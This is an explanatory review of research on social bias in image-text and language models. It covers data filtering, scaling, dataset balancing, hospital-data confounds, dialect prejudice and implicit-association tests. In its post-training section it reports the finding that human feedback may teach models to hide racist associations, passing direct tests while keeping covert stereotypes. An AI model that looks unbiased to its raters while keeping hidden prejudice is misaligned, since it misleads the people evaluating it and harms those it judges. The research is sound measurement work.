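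Filtering lowered the average error on Western tests from 23.2% to 22.1%, but raised it on tests of cultural diversity from 49.5% to 55.0%. Accuracy at naming the country of a household photograph fell from 27.5% to 17.2%. CLIP had learned what a good match between an image and a caption looks like from its own training data, so it may have rejected accurate descriptions of things that were rare in that data. However, filtering also brought the choice between "male" and "female" closer to an equal split, from 31 points away to 14. A different filter, which the team trained itself, worsened results on the cultural tests even more and left the choice 36 points from equal. A filter that removes poor captions therefore won't necessarily move every kind of bias in the same direction.

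The other experiment changed the mix of languages. Seven rare languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the data. The researchers showed the model examples in these languages more often, until each language made up 1% of the training examples. The table gives the medium-sized model's average error at matching pictures and captions in the seven languages.

| Distinct examples | Original mix | Rebalanced mix |
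|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 87.7% | 78.8% |
| 10 billion | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| 100 billion | 75.0% | 70.1% |

For a model trained on 10 billion examples, rebalancing cut the error by 5.1 points, while ten times as much data in the original mix cut it by only 2.1. Rebalancing required no new data, and it raised the error for common languages by less than one point. For a model trained on 1 billion examples, ten times as much data helped slightly more than rebalancing, probably because a model can learn only a limited amount from repeated exposure to a small number of Telugu captions. The choice between "male" and "female" also moved about 3 points closer to even at each data size, although the researchers had not adjusted anything related to gender.

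### When the larger dataset made labels worse

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports a more alarming result from a comparison of two models of the same design, trained on different public datasets. One was trained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned images from the web, and the other on LAION-2B-en, which contains 2.3 billion. Both were tested on 597 photographs of volunteers in identical grey T-shirts, who had stated their own race and gender. For each face, the model had to choose among eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All except "human being" came from a test that OpenAI had published for CLIP.

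| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| All faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Correct labels on ImageNet | 73.9% | 75.4% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have concluded that the larger dataset produced a better model.

It is less clear that the size of the dataset caused the change. There were only two data sizes, too few to establish a trend, and the datasets differed in more than size. LAION's curators kept an image only if CLIP rated its similarity to the caption above a threshold, which they lowered from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset also drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. An automatic detector flagged 0.34% of its captions as hateful, targeted or aggressive, compared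 with 0.30% in the smaller one. The models also differed in how long they were trained. Judging by their file names, the model with more data processed about 32 billion examples and the other about 13 billion, whereas DeepMind kept this number equal.

The labels also had a large effect. Seven of the eight were insulting, and the model had to give each face one of the eight. Even the model trained on the smaller dataset labeled fewer than a fifth of the faces "human being". Small changes in similarity can cause large changes in rates like these. If many faces have a similarity of 0.25 to "human being" and 0.24 to "criminal", a rise of 0.02 in their similarity to "criminal" changes the label for all of them. A fivefold increase in the rate therefore doesn't mean the underlying association became five times as strong. The result still matters, because a real product could use the labels in the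 same way.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels, a synonym for "human being" or one of the smaller models could reverse the result, but reply that they made standard choices throughout and that the harm was hard to avoid with those choices. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of selecting image-text data, shows how much can depend on the setup. In its version of OpenAI's test, the labels included combinations of race and gender, and the models labelled at most 0.1% of the faces in any group as non-human. Those models also had different training data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The models were still not fair, because they misclassified between 17% and 21% of Black, East Asian and Southeast Asian men as women.

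The LAION comparison refutes the idea that a larger dataset reliably reduces stereotyping, but it does not show that larger datasets generally increase it. It is also compatible with DeepMind's result, where adding data with the same composition left the associations unchanged. LAION's larger dataset had a different composition, which could have strengthened the associations.

### Does a larger model help?

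In DeepMind's experiment, larger models were better overall but not more equal by income. With 100 billion examples, the largest model was 5.1 points more accurate than the smallest at recognising objects from the richest homes, but only 2.1 points more accurate for the poorest. The gap between world regions did shrink, from 4.4 points to 2.7. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) cites an earlier experiment that separated the effects of model size, data size and data composition. It found that larger image-text models can amplify gender and race bias when the training data is unbalanced.

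The evidence on language models depends heavily on the test. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention in Question Answering* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) used BBQ, a set of about 58,000 questions. In one kind of question, a man and a woman attend an engineering event, and the model must say which one is the engineer. The right answer is "unknown" if the text doesn't say, but "unknown" is wrong if the text identifies the woman as the engineer.

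Accuracy rose from 49% to 89% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, and from 39% to 92% for Gemma 3. Paxton and colleagues found no simple relation between size and bias, but a model that answers 92% of the questions on this test correctly can give biased answers to at most 8%.

The researchers then took questions that a model had answered with "unknown" and asked them again without that option. Larger Qwen3 and Gemma models tended to go against the stereotype more often when the question was about something negative, and to follow it more often when it wasn't. Larger models were better at recognising that they lacked information, but their answers were not neutral when they had to guess.

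Answering "unknown" more often can also make a model look fairer than it is. Paxton and colleagues made 50 compressed versions of their models by storing numbers less precisely to save memory. Compression reduced the rate of biased answers in 26 of them, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, varied the prompt format while keeping the content the same. In the isolated format, one prompt describes a school that is hiring a maths teacher and asks whether it should hire Mary, and another asks the same about James. The comparative format asks which of the two the school should hire. Neither format mentions their qualifications. The researchers measured the parity gap, which is how often the model favours one group minus how often it favours the other. They asked each question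 25 times and reversed the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to choose the first.

Comparative prompts almost always produced larger gaps. In a test about who should receive some advantage, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a parity gap of about zero when it considered men and women separately. When it compared them, the gap was 0.77 in favour of women, meaning it chose the woman about 88% of the time. Most of the prompts asked the models to reason step by step, which made the gaps larger. Without that instruction, Llama's gap was 0.24. The difference between the formats disappeared when a prompt contained enough information to determine the answer.

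The prompt format also affected whether larger models appeared more biased. Marcuzzi and colleagues correlated parity gaps with size for 12 models, using five tests each for gender, race and religion. Larger models had significantly larger gaps in 9 of the 15 cases with comparative prompts, but in only one with isolated prompts. The 12 models came from a few families and differed in their training as well as their size, so the correlation doesn't prove that extra parameters caused the larger gaps.

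Models that take both images and text can follow a less regular pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,350 artificial portraits of students in *Edu-MMBias* to test models' associations about the students and choices between them. Among three Qwen3-VL models, bias rose from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one, then fell in the 32-billion one. In the LLaVA series it fell steadily with size, but the three models came from different releases and were trained differently, so size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues counted any departure from equal treatment as bias, including the models' tendency to favour students from poorer families.

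### Why the format matters

Suppose a model in effect rates James at 81 and Mary at 80, and approves anyone above 60. If it considers them separately, it approves both, and the parity gap is zero. If it compares them and always picks the higher rating, it chooses James, and the gap is 1. A test that considers candidates separately can therefore miss a small preference that a comparative test makes look very large.

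Consistency might also explain part of the effect of model size. If a small model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next, it might choose James 60% of the time, a gap of 0.2. A larger, more consistent model with the same slight preference might choose him 95% of the time, a gap of 0.9. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made answers both more consistent across different wordings and more biased. They did not test whether consistency explains the effect of size, and suggest instead that larger models memorise more stereotypes and use reasoning to justify them.

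The most informative test format is the one closest to how people will use the system. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants for one job is asking for a comparison, so even a slight preference could decide who gets the job. A lender that checks each applicant against a fixed cut-off is closer to the isolated format, and a slight preference would affect only applicants near the cut-off. If a system can decline to answer, a useful test must also count how often it declines when it should have answered.

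### Why scaling reduced some biases and not others

In DeepMind's experiment, more data helped most with rare languages and recognising unfamiliar places, and had no measurable effect on gender associations. This result is expected, given how the models learn. Suppose one caption in 100,000 mentions a secretary, and 80% of those captions accompany a picture of a woman. A random sample of 1 billion examples contains about 10,000 such captions, enough to estimate the 80% to within about one percentage point, and a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. A model that learns this pattern correctly will link secretaries with women however large the sample is.

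Maori is about equally rare, at one page in 100,000, but its 10,000 pages are far too few to learn a language. The error in Maori comes mostly from this shortage, so more data should eventually reduce it. Rebalancing helped because it eased the same shortage by giving rare languages a larger share of the training.

The income gap doesn't fall clearly into either category. A hundred times more data barely changed it, even though pictures from poor homes are probably scarce online, which suggests that more data should help. One possible reason is that the researchers had to match household objects from around the world to ImageNet's labels, and a label that fits a stove in a rich home may be a bad fit for a cooking fire in a poor one. If so, more pictures would not help unless the labels changed too.

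Under this mechanism, measured bias could rise or fall as a model gets larger. A larger model can fit more of the patterns in its data, including the grammar of a rare language and the link between women and "secretary". It may also be better at detecting when a question has no answer. The direction of the change depends on whether the test rewards declining to answer or forces a choice, and on what developers did to the model after pre-training.

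## Training experiments that change what the data contain

In DeepMind's experiment, training on a hundred times more web data left the link between gender and occupation about as strong as before. If models learn such links from their data, a team should be able to weaken them by changing what the data contain. How much the team can weaken them depends partly on how closely a model's associations follow its training data.

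### How closely a model's bias follows its data

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured this for the smaller of the two LAION datasets. They used a program to detect people in the images and kept about 200 million detections that were at least 30 pixels on each side. Three AI models then labelled perceived gender and ethnicity in a sample of several million. The researchers trained a classifier almost entirely on cases where all three models agreed, then used it to label the rest. In a check of 648 images, the classifier never mistook a man for a woman or the reverse. On ethnicity, it agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

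About 42% of the people in the dataset were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset, and people perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with them about three times as often as expected.

Girrbach and colleagues compared gender bias in the training data with gender bias in the models, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client". For each word, they took the pictures whose captions contained it and that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M rated the word as more similar to pictures of women or of men. They also generated 100 pictures per word with the image generator Stable Diffusion and counted the women. Finally, they fitted a straight line to predict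 a model's bias for each word from the share of women in the data.

The line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias from word to word, depending on which pictures of people the researchers used to test it, and about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's. Stable Diffusion had trained on parts of a larger dataset, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar to the smaller one. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) makes that more plausible, because its sample of 79,902 faces from that dataset also contained mostly men and a large white group, with much the same profile in the English and multilingual parts.

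These percentages show how well the data predict which words have more bias. They don't show how much bias the model adds, so balancing the data wouldn't necessarily remove 60% to 70% of the bias. Suppose women appear in 40%, 45% and 60% of the training pictures for three jobs, and a generator shows women in 20%, 35% and 80% of its pictures. A straight line fits these points perfectly, although the generator has tripled each job's distance from an even split.

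The fit also can't establish cause, because Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered data. The counts might partly stand in for other features of the pictures. To explain the remaining variation, they suggest that a word can pick up a gender association indirectly, from other words that often appear beside it, and that the training procedure may strengthen or weaken what the model learns. Allowing the line to curve explained only one to three points more of the variation. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, since changing only the test pictures moved the share explained by 14 points. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

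*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports similar evidence for text from C4, a collection of 365 million web pages used to train language models. When a question gave no basis for choosing between two ethnic groups, a question-answering model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in the collection's New York Times articles, at 4.5 points, and absent from its Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources changes which associations a model can learn.

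### Balancing men and women in the training data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the data and retrained. They trained more than 150 image-text models, most of them on 1 billion examples, and tracked two biases: a tendency to match "man" rather than "woman" to pictures unrelated to either, and a tendency to associate gender with occupation.

Their program balances data by dropping examples. Suppose a dataset is half men and half women overall, but its 1,000 pictures of secretaries show 800 women and 200 men. Keeping all the men and a quarter of the women leaves 200 of each, so the word "secretary" no longer predicts gender. The program does this for many occupations at once while also equalising the total numbers of men and women, which required discarding about 10% of the data. A second version also removed the links between gender and things that might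 stand in for an occupation, such as computers and briefcases.

Balancing reduced both biases. The second version reduced the preference for "man" more than the first did, but reduced the occupation bias less, probably because the program could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

The timing of the balanced data also affected the two biases differently. The researchers trained some models on balanced data first and original data afterwards, and others in the opposite order. The preference for "man" depended mostly on which data came last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The link between gender and occupation depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of order. A company could therefore correct the preference for "man" in an existing model with a short round of extra training on balanced data, but to correct occupational stereotypes equally well,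 it would have to use balanced data for much of the training.

A later test used a newer model design, 10 billion examples and the second version of the balancing program. The researchers showed each model a random man and a random woman and asked which one had a given occupation. For the occupation with the largest gap, the table shows how much more often each model chose one gender than the other.

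| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose the favoured gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 points means it did so about 65% of the time. Balancing the training data removed between 12% and 28% of the worst gap, which is useful but leaves most of it in place.

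In the main experiments, balancing made models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching them with captions. The program had mostly dropped pictures of people, which are rare in classification tests such as ImageNet but make up more than 40% of one common caption test. Balancing improved the newer model at both tasks. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and its score for finding the right caption rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. The balanced models in the main experiments could still tell men from women as well as before, so their lower bias did not come from ignoring gender.

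### Why balanced data can leave a model skewed

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the data is not enough by itself, and note that another team's 2019 study of image recognition had already found this. In their example, a dataset has equal numbers of male and female pilots, most of them photographed in cockpits, so the model learns to associate "pilot" with cockpits. Cockpits look like other machinery, and elsewhere in the data most people pictured with machinery are men. The model can then rate a plain portrait of a man as closer to "pilot" than a portrait of a woman, despite the equal numbers of male and female pilots.

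Balancing the data for machinery as well would remove this route, but there are many others. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that gender in image datasets correlates with the average colour of a picture and the pose of the person. Few teams would think to list those features, and each additional one makes the data harder to balance. Hooker raised much the same difficulty about data fixes in general.

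Results from Ramos and colleagues also suggest that a less biased image-text model may not make a less biased product. They built captioning and question-answering systems on top of 29 CLIP models and compared the bias of each model with the bias of the systems built on it. Across 28 combinations of measure, task and group, they found no consistent relation between the two. Their explanation is that adapting each CLIP model to work with a fixed language model made the internal representations of all 29 more alike, whatever their original biases. The bias ranking of the original models also depended on the test pictures. For example, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures containing guitars.

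### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Adding data from a new source can create a misleading correlation that neither source contained. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, demonstrated this with four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital. For each pair of hospitals and each of nine diagnostic labels, they trained one model on X-rays from one hospital and another on X-rays from both, then tested both models on new X-rays from both hospitals.

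The team divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the condition at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy for the group where it was lowest. These groups aren't defined by race or sex. Adding the second hospital's data lowered that accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the test groups came from the second hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of X-rays the same, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit in the other cases came from having more examples.

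Hospitals differ in how common each condition is among their patients. In one collection, 40% of the X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 6% in another. In a dataset that combines two such collections, knowing the hospital helps predict the diagnosis. X-rays also carry traces of the hospital that made them. Given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, a model could tell two of the four collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

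Suppose 20% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B have a disease, and some X-rays show faint signs that are five times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. A model trained only on A's records learns to give patients with these signs a 56% chance of being ill at either hospital. With a 50% cut-off, it flags them all. A model trained on both hospitals' records can detect which hospital an X-ray came from. It still gives A's patients with these signs a 56% chance but gives B's only 9%, so it misses every sick patient at B with faint signs.

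The 9% is currently correct for hospital B, and the model raises fewer false alarms there, so its overall accuracy may improve. A lower cut-off for B would catch the sick patients again. But if B later opened a lung clinic and saw many more sick patients, the model would still classify its X-rays as probably showing healthy patients.

The results fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where the worst-served group lost accuracy, the model became more accurate for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed from the hospital and less accurate for everyone else. The losses tended to be larger when the condition was rarer at the added hospital. Adding a second hospital's data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are comparatively easy to see, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see.

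Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two rates matched. In the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had made results worse, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45, but only 33 of those also beat training on the first hospital's data alone. In the 61 where adding the data had not made results worse, balancing did so in 26, probably because it discards so much data. In the example above, if B had 100,000 X-rays, raising its disease rate from 2% to 20% would mean discarding 90,000 of them.

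Other medical images carry similar clues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows tissue slides that look pink from one hospital and purple from another, in a dataset where colour is correlated with cancer. A test on slides from the same two hospitals would not expose a model that relied on colour. *SpurBreast* (2025) trained models on breast scans in which either the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's vertical alignment matched the label. Their accuracy was almost perfect in training and validation but fell to about 50% on test scans, no better than chance.

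### Choosing which hospital to add

A hospital with few records may still need outside data. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for a way to tell in advance which data would help. They trained models to predict deaths among intensive-care patients at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a patient who died had a higher risk score than one who survived. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

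One method measures how similar two hospitals are by training a simple classifier to tell their records apart. The harder they are to tell apart, the better one hospital's data should work for the other. At hospital 199, a simple model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals made no difference. Similarity predicted performance only modestly, with a correlation of about −0.3 between the classifier's score and performance on the other hospital's patients. But differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict performance.

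Higher average accuracy did not reliably come with a smaller gap between groups of patients. When data from the three most similar hospitals were added, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 33 points to 5 at hospital 443 but rose from 20 to 45 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute such swings to small samples. Each hospital had only 400 test patients, so the results are weak evidence that added data either narrows or widens the gap.

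### Whose text and pictures filters remove

Developers also change a dataset's contents when they filter it. That is a framing decision, even when engineers regard it as cleaning.

A blocklist reduced C4 by about 8%, from 395 million pages to 365 million, according to Dodge and colleagues. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted the pages that a classifier identified as African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. The blocklist cut these by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

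That comparison depends on an unreliable classifier. Three native speakers read a sample of the pages and found no recognisable features of the dialect in more than half of them. Many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The blocklist also partly worked as intended, since it removed many pages that the readers considered demeaning or unsuitable. But other kinds of filter have the problem too. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

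The same blocklist treats sentences differently depending on the gender of the people they mention. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran it and three other filters on web sentences. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The shares among all such sentences on the web would be much lower. Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

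Quality filters select text that resembles trusted sources. To choose web pages for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from random web pages, and favored pages with higher scores. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

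Subject and style explain some of the differences in the filter's scores. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I" or "you" subtracted 5. None of these features makes an article more accurate, and the filter's scores did not rise with the factual reliability of news sources either. The newspapers all used one website template, so they don't represent every school, but the results show that the filter ranks ordinary student writing partly by where it comes from.

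Image filters have the same weakness. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that CLIP, when used to select pictures from DataComp's pool, was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions. This agrees with DeepMind's experiment, where CLIP filtering made a model much worse at recognising countries.

Apart from DeepMind's, these studies examined what filters discard and did not retrain a model to measure the effect. They show why a larger crawl won't correct the proportions. If a filter removes 37% of one group's pages and 8% of everyone else's, it will remove the same shares from a crawl ten times as large. Abandoning filters would bring back the pornography and abuse they were meant to remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters found in them. The filters that reduced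 harmful content also left vulnerable groups less well represented. A developer could at least measure removal rates by group before choosing a filter, and change the rule where it discards harmless text.

### When targeted collection closes a gap

IBM's face classifier and Jigsaw's comment detector both improved after engineers added data for a group each system had served badly, but the additions worked in different ways.

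IBM's problem was probably mostly a shortage of examples. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a dataset of 20,000 faces, or 1,000 faces. If the part of the group's error caused by this shortage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, 10,000 examples would cut that part by about two-thirds. The company could reach that number by collecting 9,000 more faces from the group alone. If it kept the original mix, it would have to collect 180,000 more faces, and accuracy would also improve for the other groups, so the gap might close more slowly.

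Jigsaw's problem was a misleading association. If 60% of the training comments that contain "gay" are abusive, more comments from the same source will also be about 60% abusive. Adding harmless sentences that contain the word lowers that share. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues made the same kind of correction for secretaries, but they discarded data to do it. Jigsaw's case was also easier, because the engineers knew which word caused the errors and could search for it, whereas nobody can list everything that makes a model associate pilots with men.

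In both cases, engineers chose the new examples to fix a known error, whereas adding data indiscriminately does not target any error. Choosing examples this way works only if the labels for the affected group are at least as accurate as those for other groups. Neither company's result came from a controlled comparison with an equal amount of untargeted data. DeepMind's test of rebalancing rare languages comes closer to such a comparison. At 10 billion examples, rebalancing outperformed a tenfold increase in data.

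Targeted collection can still go wrong in the way the X-ray experiments did. Suppose a hospital has few records of Black patients and obtains more from a second hospital where the disease is much rarer. The model gets the examples it lacked, but it can also learn that patients from the second hospital, who make up most of the Black patients in its data, are usually healthy. Recruiting more Black patients at the first hospital would avoid this. If that isn't possible, the team could collect records of sick and healthy patients from the second hospital in the same proportions as at the first, then check the model's accuracy separately for sick Black patients at each hospital.

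## Tests of language models after corrective training

Developers can balance the data a language model learns from, and they also try to correct the model afterwards, in post-training. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to a prompt and human raters choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

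Corrective training based on human ratings can change a model's answers without changing the association behind them, because a rater usually judges one conversation at a time. If someone asks what Black people are like and the model answers with an insult, any rater can see the problem. If someone asks for career advice in a dialect common among Black Americans and the model suggests becoming a cook, the answer seems reasonable on its own. The bias is visible only when that answer is compared with the model's answer to the same question in standard English, perhaps "economist", which the rater never sees. The training therefore discourages the insult but doesn't correct the career advice.

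The reward model can also be biased. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), cited by Haq and Saldías in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), found that reward models often gave lower ratings to African American Language and were about 4% less accurate on it.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, ran the first major test for this kind of hidden association. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a version in Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its pair begins "I am so happy". The test has three steps:

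1. The researchers put a tweet into an unfinished sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like.
2. They record the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
3. They do the same with the other version of the tweet and compare the probabilities.

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, it associates the word with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues call this a covert stereotype because the prompt never mentions race. They measured overt stereotypes by asking about African Americans directly.

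The researchers tested 12 models from five families, released between 2019 and 2023. For GPT-4, the newest, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", while the five most strongly linked to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Overall, the adjectives linked to the dialect were less favourable than those Americans gave for Black people in a 1933 survey, the most negative in a series that runs to 2012. The comparison is loose because the people surveyed were describing a named group, while the models were completing sentences about tweets.

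The models also linked the dialect to less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the occupations most associated with it, and psychologist, professor and economist among the least. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases with the dialect and 62.1% with standard English. For defendants already said to have committed murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with the dialect and 22.8% with standard English. These figures show that dialect alone can shift a model's decision about someone, but they don't estimate what a real legal tool would do, because no court would decide a case on one short text.

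In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, neither a general bias against dialects nor a tendency to rate any non-standard English poorly could adequately explain the results. The models also produced stronger stereotypes in response to tweets with more features of African American English.

Larger models understood the dialect better and had weaker overt stereotypes, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. To examine the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

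| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the two rows more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, almost entirely because the overt stereotypes improved. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. A more cautious reading is that it improved the overt stereotypes, which raters could see, and left the covert ones roughly unchanged. The evidence also comes from only one pair of models, which differed in more than human feedback.

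### Dialect tests of newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When it rated them one at a time, the standard versions scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, though most of the differences were small or moderate. When it rated both versions of a tweet together, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek. Marcuzzi and colleagues found the same effect when models compared named job applicants.

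Later models than those in the first study therefore still show the bias, but this test probably overstates how much of it concerns character. The models rated the tweets rather than the people who wrote them. When they rated tweets one at a time, the largest differences were in articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which partly describe style. There was almost no difference in determination, which does not describe style.

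Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling a model which dialect it was reading often made the differences larger in side-by-side ratings. They present this as contrary to the result of Hofmann and colleagues, who named a racial group rather than a dialect. But post-training could easily have addressed bias against named racial groups and not bias against named dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) fits that explanation. The models tested linked dialect speakers to negative traits, more strongly when the prompt named the dialect than when it only contained dialect text. Larger models within a family were again more biased.

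*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, continue a text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the full set of tweets, all six tended to switch to standard English. The models also labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Imperfect translation could explain some of these differences. But for Google's Gemma 3, about 13% of the labels still differed in a stricter check that kept only natural-sounding tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back.

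### Models that pass direct tests

After corrective training, language models do much better on tests that ask about groups openly. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), published by Bai, Wang and colleagues in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, reports that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard benchmarks. The largest models that Paxton and colleagues tested also did well on BBQ. This benefits anyone who asks a chatbot about a group of people and no longer gets a stereotype.

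Bai and colleagues then gave models a less direct task, adapted from the Implicit Association Test. The original test measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, "men" and "career" share a button, compared with when "women" and "career" do. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the adapted test gives it a list of words and asks it to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, beside each. The score is:

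score = (share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

If the model gives Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57. An even split gives 0, and a complete match with the stereotype gives 1. Bai and colleagues tested for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of them. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) later used the same method on seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. None showed bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

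Models that write out their reasoning before answering can show much less implicit bias. Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the test on the 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning (*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*).

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
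| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The score fell by more than two-thirds for OpenAI's models and for Claude. For Claude, the share of words matched to the stereotype dropped from about 79% to 59%, where 50% is an even split. The comparison is cleaner for Claude because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in one model, while for OpenAI they compared two separate models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

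The next test used words with no connection to social groups. "Cause" is neutral in meaning but usually appears near words for bad things, such as "damage", while "restore" usually appears near words for good ones. The models had learned these associations too, and reasoning did not significantly reduce them. Reasoning therefore probably gives the model a chance to apply what post-training taught it about stereotypes, rather than weakening learned associations in general. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes something similar in ChatGPT, which pointed out the bias in its own word pairings as soon as the user prompted it to reconsider.

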